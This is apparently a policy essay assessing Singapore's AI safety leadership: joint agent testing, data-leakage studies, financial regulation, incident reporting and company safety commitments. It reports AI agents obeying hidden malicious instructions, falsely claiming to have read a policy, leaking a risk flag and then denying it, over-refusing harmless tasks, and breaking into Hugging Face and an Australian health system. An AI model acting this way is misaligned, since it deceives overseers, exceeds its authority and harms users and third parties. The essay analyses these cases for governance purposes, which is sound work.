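In Singapore's part of the testing, two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools to carry them out. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. Still others were easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

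The larger agent passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or misusing a tool. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks correctly. Automated judges assessed the agents less reliably than they had assessed chatbots. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent.

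Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to treat such simulations responsibly.

For the cybersecurity part, testers gave two open models 119 hacking exercises and varied the settings. The choice of exercises affected the results most. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. More randomness in the output lowered Model E's performance but not Model F's. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, mistakenly swaps the two models, which matters to anyone reusing the settings.

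### What Korea and Singapore found together

In a follow-up of their own, the South Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak information during ordinary office work, when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the first round, in which one agent failed to open a company's data-sharing policy, said it had read it, and followed a policy it had made up.

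*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round of testing with different models and 12 tasks, such as onboarding new staff and handling refunds. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each of three agents, for a total of 720 runs. An automated judge then answered specific questions, such as whether an email contained a password. If the agent never sent the email, the judge marked the question as not applicable, so that an agent would not be rated as careful merely because it had failed at the task.

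The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

| Tasks and agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's tasks, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's tasks, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's tasks, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

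When agents broke a rule, they had often recognised that it applied. One recognised that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk flag on the account, then disclosed the flag and falsely reported that it had not. In another task, a persistent customer asked for confidential details about a supplier. In Singapore's runs of this task, Models A and C completed every step correctly, but none of their runs was fully safe.

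The two institutes' overall figures look fairly close, although Baek and colleagues take their differences as a sign of how hard such tests are to reproduce. Five of the six pairs in the table lie within five percentage points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap reflects how often the model finished the work correctly, since nearly all of its runs were fully safe in both places. The institutes' results were much further apart in the first round, when the best agent scored 39 per cent in Singapore and 8 per cent in Korea. The models and some of the tasks changed between rounds, so the comparison is loose, but the two teams seem to have learned how to get similar results.

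### Singapore's institute and Britain's

The British institute is far better equipped than Singapore's, though the public figures don't allow an exact comparison. Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million, then roughly £30 million. Britain's began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Both sums are founding grants, and Singapore's institute does not appear to publish a current budget or headcount. The Korean report credits four people from it, which may mean the team is small.

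Access to models matters more than money. Britain's institute has tested unreleased models since at least 2024, when it and its American counterpart examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. For the second Korean round, Singapore used models that developers already offered through their ordinary interfaces. Singapore appears to have no public agreement that gives it regular access to unreleased models.

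The British institute reports on what the newest agents can do and when they break the rules, as in the nineteen unsanctioned actions it recorded in 2026. Singapore's joint reports are mostly about how to test, and they do not identify which model produced which result. Institutes that work with Singapore have also adopted Britain's Inspect software. Korea built its test environment on Inspect, while Singapore used an in-house system.

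Singapore meets part of the competence criterion. Institutes from larger countries worked from its instructions, and Korea ran Singapore's tasks independently and got broadly similar results on safety. Singapore has also published enough detail for others to find the weaknesses in its methods. However, it has yet to show publicly that it can find a dangerous fault that a frontier model's developer missed.

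### Does testing released models matter?

None of this gives Singapore a say over which frontier models reach the public. Mistral and Google had released their models before the language test began, so a bad result could not delay them, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Because the test results do not name the models, customers cannot avoid the weaker one and its developer does not have to explain its performance. Lim, who is broadly sympathetic to Singapore's approach, concedes that it is worst at dealing with failures in the underlying model, rather than in the products that local companies build on it.

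Defenders can reply that multilingual testing fills a gap that larger institutes left. Testers rely heavily on English benchmarks, and even a rich institute cannot easily hire reviewers for every language. A weakness in Kiswahili also matters outside East Africa, because someone in London with a translation tool can exploit it. Singapore continued this work in 2026 with a red-teaming challenge whose partners included institutes in Brunei, Cambodia, China, India and Indonesia. Early observations from IMDA (2026) suggest that weaker safeguards in some languages could be easier for attackers to get round.

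The reply is right about the value of the work but does not answer the objection about influence. Vij and colleagues recommend, for example, that developers train models on material written in each language rather than translated from English, but developers are free to ignore such advice. There is no public sign that Mistral or Google changed a model because of the exercise. The prompts also dealt with ordinary crime, privacy and copyright. A test of whether models give more help with biological weapons in Telugu than in English would be closer to what worries governments about frontier AI. However, an institute could hardly publish the prompts for such a test, and it would need the developer's cooperation to run the test before a model's release.

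## How small states regulate AI at home

Singapore's testers cannot make a foreign developer change a model, but its government has full authority over the banks, hospitals and employers that use AI in the country. So far it has mostly given them guidance. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) calls this "quasi-regulation", in which a government presses businesses to behave in a certain way without formally requiring it. Singapore still has no general AI law.

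### Singapore's frameworks, guidelines and laws

The most general guidance is a series of voluntary Model AI Governance Frameworks. IMDA launched the first at the World Economic Forum in 2019 and revised it in 2020. Allen and colleagues read the launch as a way of announcing that Singapore was open for business but expected some minimum standards. The framework's most practical idea is that a company should estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI decision, then decide how closely a person needs to be involved. For example, a shop can let software recommend shoes unsupervised, but a hospital should keep a doctor in charge of treatment.

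The 2024 framework for generative AI also covers the companies that build models. It suggests, for example, that developers disclose their safety measures in a standard form, similar to a food label. The newest framework, from January 2026, is for organisations that deploy AI agents. It recommends that they require human review before an agent takes a high-stakes or irreversible action, and that they tell users when they are dealing with an agent and what data it can access.

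Industry regulators have gone into more detail. The health ministry has updated its guidelines on AI in healthcare. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has done the most. In March 2026 it released a toolkit on managing AI risk, and the banks' association published a handbook on generative AI four days later, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. On 7 October MAS issued guidelines for all financial institutions, covering all forms of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, and that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

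A bank that ignores MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can count the lapse against the bank in its risk assessment, and it also controls the bank's licence. IMDA has no such power over an ordinary company that ignores the agent framework.

Singapore's binding rules on AI come mostly from statutes that were not written specifically for AI. In October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) listed several for parliament, including the Personal Data Protection Act and the Broadcasting Act. Nine months later MDDI (2026) explained how others apply. Once the Workplace Fairness Act takes effect, employers that use AI to choose staff will have to follow its fair-hiring rules. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police disrupt scams that use AI. A 2024 amendment to election law addresses AI more directly by targeting digitally generated or manipulated content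 that misrepresents candidates during an election.

These laws all regulate how people use AI, and none covers how developers train frontier models or what they must test before release.

### When a bank's agent loses a customer's money

Suppose that in December 2027 a customer of a Singapore bank asks its AI agent to pay a builder's invoice for S$4,000. A fraudster has hidden an instruction in the invoice file. The agent follows it and sends the fraudster S$40,000 and the customer's account details. The bank built the agent on an American company's model.

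| Rule | How it applies | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | A person should have approved a large, irreversible payment | Nobody |
| MAS guidelines | The bank's board and managers should have overseen the agent's risks | MAS, as the bank's supervisor |
| Personal Data Protection Act | The bank had to take reasonable care of the account details | The data protection commission, which can fine the bank |
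| Criminal law | The fraudster committed an offence | Police and prosecutors |
| Contract and negligence | The bank owed the customer what its terms promised, and reasonable care | The customer, in court |

The date matters because the guidelines take effect in two stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists oversight and risk-management systems under 2027 and controls over an AI system's life cycle under 2028. The bank's directors should therefore have a policy on agents by December 2027, but the detailed controls most likely to catch a bad payment are not due for another ten months.

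Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper on safeguards for agents that MAS, banks and technology firms published in July 2026. Under these safeguards, a checkpoint compares an agent's action with its mandate and risk limits before the action goes through, and records the result. A limit of S$4,000 would have stopped this payment. Firms have tested the idea in payments and wealth management, but the white paper does not oblige any bank to use it.

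None of the regulators in the table would automatically get the customer's money back. If the police cannot recover it and the bank refuses a refund, the customer has to bring a claim. Allen and colleagues note that Singapore has no product liability laws, so the customer would have to rely on contract or negligence, and the bank's terms may well put some of the risk on the customer. The outcome could depend on what a careful bank would have done. In August 2026, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to those who deploy autonomous agents. MDDI (2026) replied that controls should match the system's risks and level of autonomy, which is sensible but would not settle a lawsuit. A judge might treat the agent framework as evidence of good practice but would not have to.

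The American developer is the hardest party to regulate. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the guidelines hold a bank accountable for AI that others built or run for it. This protects customers, because the bank cannot simply blame its supplier. But the developer then answers mainly to the bank, under a contract the developer probably wrote.

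### Why Singapore prefers guidance

Ministers most often say that the technology is not ready for firm rules. In July 2026 Teo said that the safety problems of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). If a government made a particular test compulsory today, the test might turn out to measure the wrong thing. The joint testing exercises support this worry, since their automated judges were often wrong about agents. In its July reply to parliament, MDDI also said that guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy.

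This is a good reason not to require a pass mark, but companies can meet some duties without mature testing standards, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine or reporting that one of their agents broke into somebody's computer.

Market size is another reason. If Singapore imposed a costly requirement on frontier developers, they could withhold a product there and lose little, while local firms would suffer most. This argument does not apply to most of the companies that deploy the developers' models. A bank with a Singapore licence, for example, must obey Singapore's rules to serve its customers there.

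Guidance is also quick to change. IMDA published a framework for agents in January 2026 without waiting for parliament. Allen and colleagues add that the government can legislate unusually fast, which makes it less risky to wait. The election amendment took about five weeks from introduction to passage in 2024. However, since the government can act this quickly, the lack of a law on high-risk AI reflects its decision not to have one yet rather than a slow parliament.

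Ministers have less reason to stress investment than their other motives in a debate on safety, but Singapore's 2023 national AI strategy is open about it. The strategy aims to make the country a "credible leader and preferred site" for developing and using AI, though a country may not always be able to have both leadership and investment. Allen and colleagues suspect that foreign policy matters too, and that Singapore prefers soft law in some measure, "possibly large", because it is trying to steer between the United States and China.

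### One agency with three roles

The tension between these aims is unusually visible at IMDA, which describes itself in the playbook for small states as having "three concurrent hats": economic developer, regulator and social leveller. Its work as a developer includes helping companies adopt digital technology and funding research. As a regulator, it is responsible for rules on data, AI and digital infrastructure, and as a social leveller, it is meant to make sure that poorer or older residents are not left behind.

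The three aims are often compatible. A scam-ridden payment system, for example, is bad for business, for the regulator's reputation and for pensioners. The aims conflict when a safeguard would delay an investment or make a popular service more expensive. Officials at a separate regulator could argue for the safeguard in public and leave ministers to decide whether to overrule them. Inside IMDA, the same management can settle the disagreement before outsiders know about it.

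IMDA answers that it can consider AI together with its effects on the economy and society. This is a reasonable defence in a country of six million people, where few officials understand AI well and splitting them between two agencies might leave neither with enough. Working closely with companies also teaches a regulator what companies can do. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that IMDA is exploring with Google, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Infoblox whether the internet's domain name system could also identify agents. The project depends on those companies, but Google is also a frontier developer and one of the country's large investors, and IMDA would have to be willing to act against it if necessary.

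Singapore's record suggests that agencies that both promote and regulate an industry can still enforce the law where one exists. The data protection commission, which is part of IMDA, fined the public health system's technology company S$750,000 in 2019 after hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients. MAS also has both roles. Its *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026) announces a body meant to speed up the adoption of new financial technology, yet in 2016 MAS ordered BSI, a Swiss-owned private bank, to close over money laundering. The conflict between the two roles is more likely to affect whether an agency asks for new powers, and there is little public evidence of what IMDA has advised.

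### What would make the rules binding

MPs from the ruling party and the opposition have repeatedly asked the government when it would turn guidance into law. In its replies from October 2025 to November 2026, the government gave some idea of its thinking but did not specify a threshold for doing so.

In the first, Andre Low of the opposition asked for a specific plan to regulate agents. MDDI answered that many of their risks were "extensions of existing challenges", that existing rules applied, and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked xAI's chatbot Grok, Cai asked whether Singapore would make content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk tools. MDDI (2026) said that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that policy would change as they matured. Here the ministry came closest to stating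 a condition for changing policy, but it did not say how mature the standards would have to be or who would judge.

In May, Sylvia Lim, another opposition MP, asked what triggers would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named none, but said it would monitor how each sector used agents, learn from practice abroad and adjust the framework as necessary.

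The July reply went further. Alex Yeo, an MP from the ruling party, asked the ministry to explain the updated national strategy's promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". The ministry gave three factors: how an organisation uses the technology, what kind of harm may result, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The ministry said that if they do not, and officials can design a suitable response, the government will act in time. These factors are sensible but would apply to almost any technology. The ministry did not directly answer Yeo's other question, whether it would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about jobs. When Cai asked in August about mandatory rules for high-consequence uses, the ministry referred him to the July reply.

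An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health system in June. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but told the Australian authorities only weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). In October, Teo told parliament that no Singaporean agency had received a report of such an attack and that the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. Answering further questions the next day, her deputy, Tan Kiat How, again called the risks extensions of existing challenges. He said the government was reviewing how to "adapt and strengthen" its frameworks, the same words MDDI had used a year earlier.

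Tan Kiat How said that sectoral regulators already work with the operators of critical services, such as power and banking, to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not" (paraphrased in Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Binding duties may therefore appear first in individual sectors, without a general AI law.

The latest reply, on 4 November, answered a proposal for a national registry where anyone could check an AI agent's identity and authority. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the purpose but said only that the government would assess whether a registry "may eventually be needed". The government is meanwhile building its own registry of the agents that public agencies use and the officer responsible for each.

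### Other small states

Finland and Estonia took the opposite course by joining other EU members in a binding law, the AI Act. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed duties for listed high-risk uses, including deciding who gets a loan or a job. The Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most uses. Finland's law on national supervision took effect on 1 January 2026 and divided the work among existing regulators.

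European law might not help the bank customer much more than Singapore's. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but not making a payment, so the customer would depend mainly on banking and contract law there too. Legislators also drafted the Act before companies were using agents widely. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that supplies an agent may have duties under the AI Act, data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act all at once. However, a European company must normally make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, whereas Singapore's framework only recommends this.

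A 2025 proposal, summarised in a Council of the EU document, would loosen the EU's binding rules by cutting some registration and monitoring duties. It would also give the Commission's AI Office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models. Finland and Estonia would lose some work to the office, but it would be better placed than an Estonian regulator to question a frontier developer.

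Norway gets much the same AI law as EU members but has less say in it. It belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to three non-members. Norway has to apply an EU act once the area's joint committee adds it to the agreement, but it has no vote when the EU adopts the act. In June 2025 the government opened a consultation on a draft law that would bring the AI Act into Norwegian law. With that law in place, Norway could consistently ask other countries to accept binding rules, though it could hardly claim to have led them in doing so.

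Switzerland's approach is the closest to Singapore's. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to amend the laws of individual sectors where necessary rather than pass a general AI act. But it also decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Switzerland signed the following month. The government gave itself until the end of 2026 to prepare draft legislation for consultation. Ratification constrains a government to some degree, because other parties can ask what it has done. They can ask little about companies, since the treaty mainly concerns public authorities and lets each state decide how to deal with private firms.

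The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, years before most countries considered it, but has mostly relied on strategies and a voluntary charter of 12 principles from 2024. Some binding rules exist in its free zones, which write their own commercial law. The Dubai International Financial Centre, for example, added rules on autonomous systems to its data protection regime in 2023. The UAE's conflict of aims is sharper than Singapore's because the state also has a stake in the AI industry. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm, has invested in OpenAI, so a strict rule on frontier models could reduce the value of the state's stake.

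### Consistency and independence

Singapore's domestic rules match some of what it asks of others, since it recommends testing and human oversight both at home and abroad. The government's internal registry of AI agents is a good sign, because the government is accepting a requirement that it has not yet imposed on companies.

Incident reporting is the weak point. On 24 September 2026, Tan Kiat How said that countries could find common ground on it (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Two days later, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. On 7 October, another MP, Alex Yam, asked whether AI developers had to notify Singapore promptly of incidents. Tan Kiat How replied that the government "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility, that Singapore could not wait for others to report that they were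 hacking it, and that existing reporting rules would remain under review. He did not cite any duty on developers to notify Singapore.

Singapore could require a developer to report when its model breaks into a Singaporean system, without any new testing standard or treaty. It already requires the owners of critical computer systems to report attacks, but owners cannot report attacks they have not noticed. Singapore must still defend itself, because criminals will not file reports, but AI developers might, as OpenAI did when it eventually told Australia. The extra burden on developers would be small, since California's Senate Bill 53 already requires the largest of them to report critical safety incidents to the state.

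A defender could call Singapore a conditional pusher, but it has not announced a clear condition. Ministers have mentioned mature standards, inadequate existing measures and developments abroad. These are compatible, but nobody outside the government could tell when they had been met. On 2 October Teo herself called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient, as CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) reports. The July reply was about whether the law was adequate, not whether company safeguards were. But if the companies are not doing enough and no law makes them do more, the government's own test looks close to met.

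There is more evidence of Singapore's independence than its gentle AI policy suggests. In September 2025 the police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order Meta to act against scammers who were impersonating officials on Facebook, and threatened a fine of up to S$1 million. The government did this despite Singapore's small market and Meta's position as a large American company and frontier developer. But the order concerned a social network, and voters notice scams every day. Singapore has not yet used its law this way against a developer over a model's safety. When Grok produced sexualised images of real people, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, while MDDI pointed parliament to Singapore's existing online-safety codes. This restraint may have been good judgement rather than fear of offending xAI or Washington, but it leaves the government's independence on frontier AI untested.

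## Whether voluntary rules without penalties defeat the claim

Singapore recommends that companies test their AI systems and keep people in charge of risky decisions, but a frontier developer that ignores this advice breaks no law. Critics can turn that into an argument against the country's claim to leadership:

1. Competition rewards AI companies for cutting safety work.
2. Guidance without penalties does not change that.
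3. A state that asks others for less than the problem needs is not leading on safety.

If all three statements are true, a country with voluntary rules may be a good host and a useful tester, but it is not helping to lead the effort to make frontier AI safe.

Different critics make different parts of this argument. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of ways to govern AI, makes the points about competition and penalties. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Manoj Harjani doubts that Singapore's approach can deal with serious risks to safety and security. Trajano, in a September 2025 brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, thinks that growing risks call for more binding rules in Southeast Asia, with Singapore as a possible benchmark. Neither Harjani nor Trajano goes as far as the third statement,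 and Harjani credits Singapore with a "leadership position".

### Whether competition punishes caution

Suppose two companies are about to release rival models, and a proper test for dangerous abilities takes six weeks. If one company skips the test, it reaches customers first, and the other has a reason to skip it next time. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, expected competition to push firms to release models even when they knew serious harm was probable.

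That is a single anonymous opinion, but some companies have written similar reasoning into their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from an American advocacy group, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

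Defenders of voluntary rules answer that competition can also reward safety. Lim quotes Teo as saying that safety is "not viewed as a brake on innovation" but as part of what Singapore offers investors. Banks and hospitals will not build AI into important systems unless they trust it, so a developer with good evidence of safety should win their business.

Customers will pay for protection against dangers they face themselves. A bank, for example, will pay for a model that does not leak its data. It has much less reason to pay a developer to stop a model from breaking into somebody else's network during testing, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. The victims of the worst accidents and misuse may never have bought anything from the developer, so the critics are right about competition when it comes to those dangers.

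### How well companies keep their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to let outsiders attack their models in search of faults, and to protect model weights, the files that a thief would need to run a copy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and tried to answer them from what each company had published by the end of 2024.

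The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure only what companies disclosed, and some may have done more. A company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft, and Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories hardly develop models. The scores also don't measure what the commitments achieved, since a company might have hired outside testers without them. But the White House set up no system for checking compliance, so outsiders can assess little beyond what the companies disclosed.

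After the 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

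The scores measure how much the companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. An outsider could hardly tell whether a company had broken such a promise. G42, an Abu Dhabi company among the twelve, is one of only four that mention anything like an executive in charge of risk, though it gives no details.

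Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, and they accept that low scores are natural in such a young field. They also found that a company could score 54 per cent just by matching the best competitor on each criterion. Competition evidently doesn't rule out better promises, since some company has already made each of them.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers failed six of the nine companies on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very powerful systems.

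Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for tough action on AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add safeguards of their own. The grades also cover safety work in general, so they are weak evidence of whether companies keep particular promises. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions and is more relevant, since a company that can rewrite a pledge whenever it becomes inconvenient never has to break it.

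None of this research compares companies under voluntary rules with similar companies under binding ones, so it cannot show how much penalties would help. It does show that frontier developers have kept their commitments unevenly, worded them loosely and changed some important ones. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also called for stronger incentives and accountability, because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Critics can therefore cite Singapore's own project against its reliance on guidance.

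### What a penalty changes

A company that is thinking of skipping a safety test will compare the gain with what it stands to lose. Let *G* be the gain, *p* the chance that someone finds out, *F* the fine, and *L* any other loss, such as cancelled contracts. The company has a financial reason to run the test only if

*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *G*

Suppose the company earns an extra $50 million by skipping the test and releasing earlier, has a one in two chance of being discovered, and has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion. These figures and the value of the lost contracts in the table are invented. The two fines are California's maximum for a company that breaks its own safety framework once and the EU's general maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

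| If someone finds out | Loss | Expected loss | Does skipping the test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| California fines the company $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| The EU fines it 3 per cent of turnover | $600 million | $300 million | No |
| There is no fine, but customers cancel contracts | $150 million | $75 million | No |

Guidance can therefore work without a fine if customers care enough, and a small fine does little more than guidance. The chance of discovery matters just as much. If that chance fell from one in two to one in twenty, even the EU's fine would cost the company only $30 million on average, and the company would again profit from skipping the test.

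A law therefore needs inspectors as well as penalties. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how people who share models and data on Hugging Face refer to the EU's AI Act. By 3 September 2026, about a month after some of the Act's transparency duties began to apply, 1,394 description pages on the site mentioned the Act. On 1,128 of them, the publisher mostly just stated who was responsible for complying, without explaining how anyone had complied. The count was made early, and some publishers may comply without naming the Act. Still, a reader would learn roughly as little about compliance from these pages as from many voluntary pledges.

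### The rules of twenty jurisdictions

If leadership required binding duties on developers, very few governments would qualify. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one of them. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
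- evaluating models or checking claims about them
- banning dangerous uses or abilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The researchers included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or responded to risks specific to such models. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a result. Experts on each jurisdiction checked the findings. The final set contained 101 documents with 382 provisions.

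Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. That count is generous because it includes Germany, which qualifies only through EU law, and Chile, whose provisions are all in a bill that has not passed. Elsewhere in the study the figure is fifteen. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

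Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But their detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as a binding evaluation provision for developers. The safest reading is that at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a requirement, and neither is a small state.

Singapore has 27 provisions in 13 documents, three of them binding, and it covers all four areas. The coverage is thin in places. Singapore has only one provision on assessing systemic risk, and its framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a severity threshold but doesn't set the threshold. On evaluation, Schwab and colleagues group Singapore with India as governments that publish voluntary methods. The only firm commitment they found was the government's own pledge, in its 2023 strategy, to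 test frontier models.

Switzerland has one document in the sample, which is non-binding and contains only prohibitions. An expert reviewer attributed this to Swiss reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. The UAE has 32 provisions, more than Singapore, but none covers incident reporting. Only two are binding, and both apply inside Dubai's financial free zone. Norway, Finland, Estonia and Rwanda are not in the sample as separate jurisdictions, although it covers the EU rules that bind Finland and Estonia.

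A large number of provisions can make a set of rules look stricter than it is. Israel has only eight provisions, but some direct financial firms to report suspected crimes involving deepfakes through the existing anti-money-laundering system, where reporting is already a legal duty. Those provisions probably affect banks more than a longer text that no regulator enforces.

Schwab and colleagues coded what documents require and did not observe what companies do. They also derived their four areas partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. Even so, their figures make it hard to call Singapore unusually lax. Japan, with about twenty times Singapore's population, has no binding provisions, and Britain's are in two laws that place no duty on model developers. But a critic can still argue that the whole group requires too little.

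### How guidance becomes a duty

Lim predicts that Singapore's guidance could harden into requirements through government purchasing, insurance and companies' checks on their suppliers. For example, a hospital group could refuse to buy a chatbot without an AI Verify report, or an insurer could charge more to cover an untested one. A supplier that signs a contract promising certain tests risks a lawsuit if it skips them, even though parliament has passed no law requiring them. In the formula above, the buyer has raised *L*. Lim notes that some regulators and contracts already require companies to show how they tested a system, but the wider change is still a forecast.

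Schwab and colleagues found signs of the same process in three other countries. The AI guidance that the UAE's central bank issued in 2026 is voluntary in form, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. In Japan, companies that want to sell generative AI to the government must meet the testing requirements in its purchasing guideline. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and after some resistance, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites began to identify themselves as machines. The evidence for these practical effects comes mostly from a few expert reviewers and interviewees, because the documents do not show them.

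In all three countries the pressure fell mainly on companies that use or sell AI systems, and only indirectly, if at all, on those that train frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions in sector-specific documents that call for an evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Three come from Singapore's health authorities, so Singapore has at least tried to address the model as well as the hospitals that use it, though none of the four provisions is enforceable.

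The safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit are the best-documented case of a voluntary practice for frontier developers becoming a duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million per violation. The EU's approach is softer. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the Commission a framework that meets set criteria.

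The voluntary stage probably made these rules easier to pass, because legislators could require a kind of document that companies had already shown they could write. It also left a weakness, because companies have a reason to promise less if the law punishes them for breaking their own promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. The governments that turned the practice into law had large markets or, in California's case, the developers' headquarters. A small state can help start such a practice, but it will usually depend on other governments to make it law.

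None of Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI has become law. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because the major frontier developers never signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law either, because the government's priority was to help companies commercialise the technology. Guidance is most likely to become law if the major companies have already accepted it and a government with power over them wants to go further. Canada's code met neither condition, and Singapore's guidance has so far met neither for frontier developers.

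### Whether asking for less rules out leadership

Supporters of Singapore's approach have good reasons for asking for less than a binding law. One is that an early law may fix the wrong test in place. The EU has already postponed many of its rules on high-risk AI to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026). Schwab and colleagues found that most official documents that call for a test do not specify what result counts as passing. A country that wanted to legislate a pass mark in 2026 would therefore have had few examples to follow.

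But the EU moved the compliance dates without dropping the duties, and it kept its rules for general-purpose models in force. Companies there know when they will have to comply, whereas companies in Singapore have no such date, except in a few supervised sectors such as banking.

Another reason, Lim argues, is that a small economy's statutes cannot by themselves change how companies build frontier models. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks that even middle powers waste their effort when they try to constrain frontier development, and should govern how people use AI instead. This argument convincingly defends Singapore's decision not to pass a law on training, but it also narrows the claim to leadership. A government that regulates only how its own banks and hospitals use AI protects its residents, and others may want to copy it, but it has not changed what frontier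 developers do.

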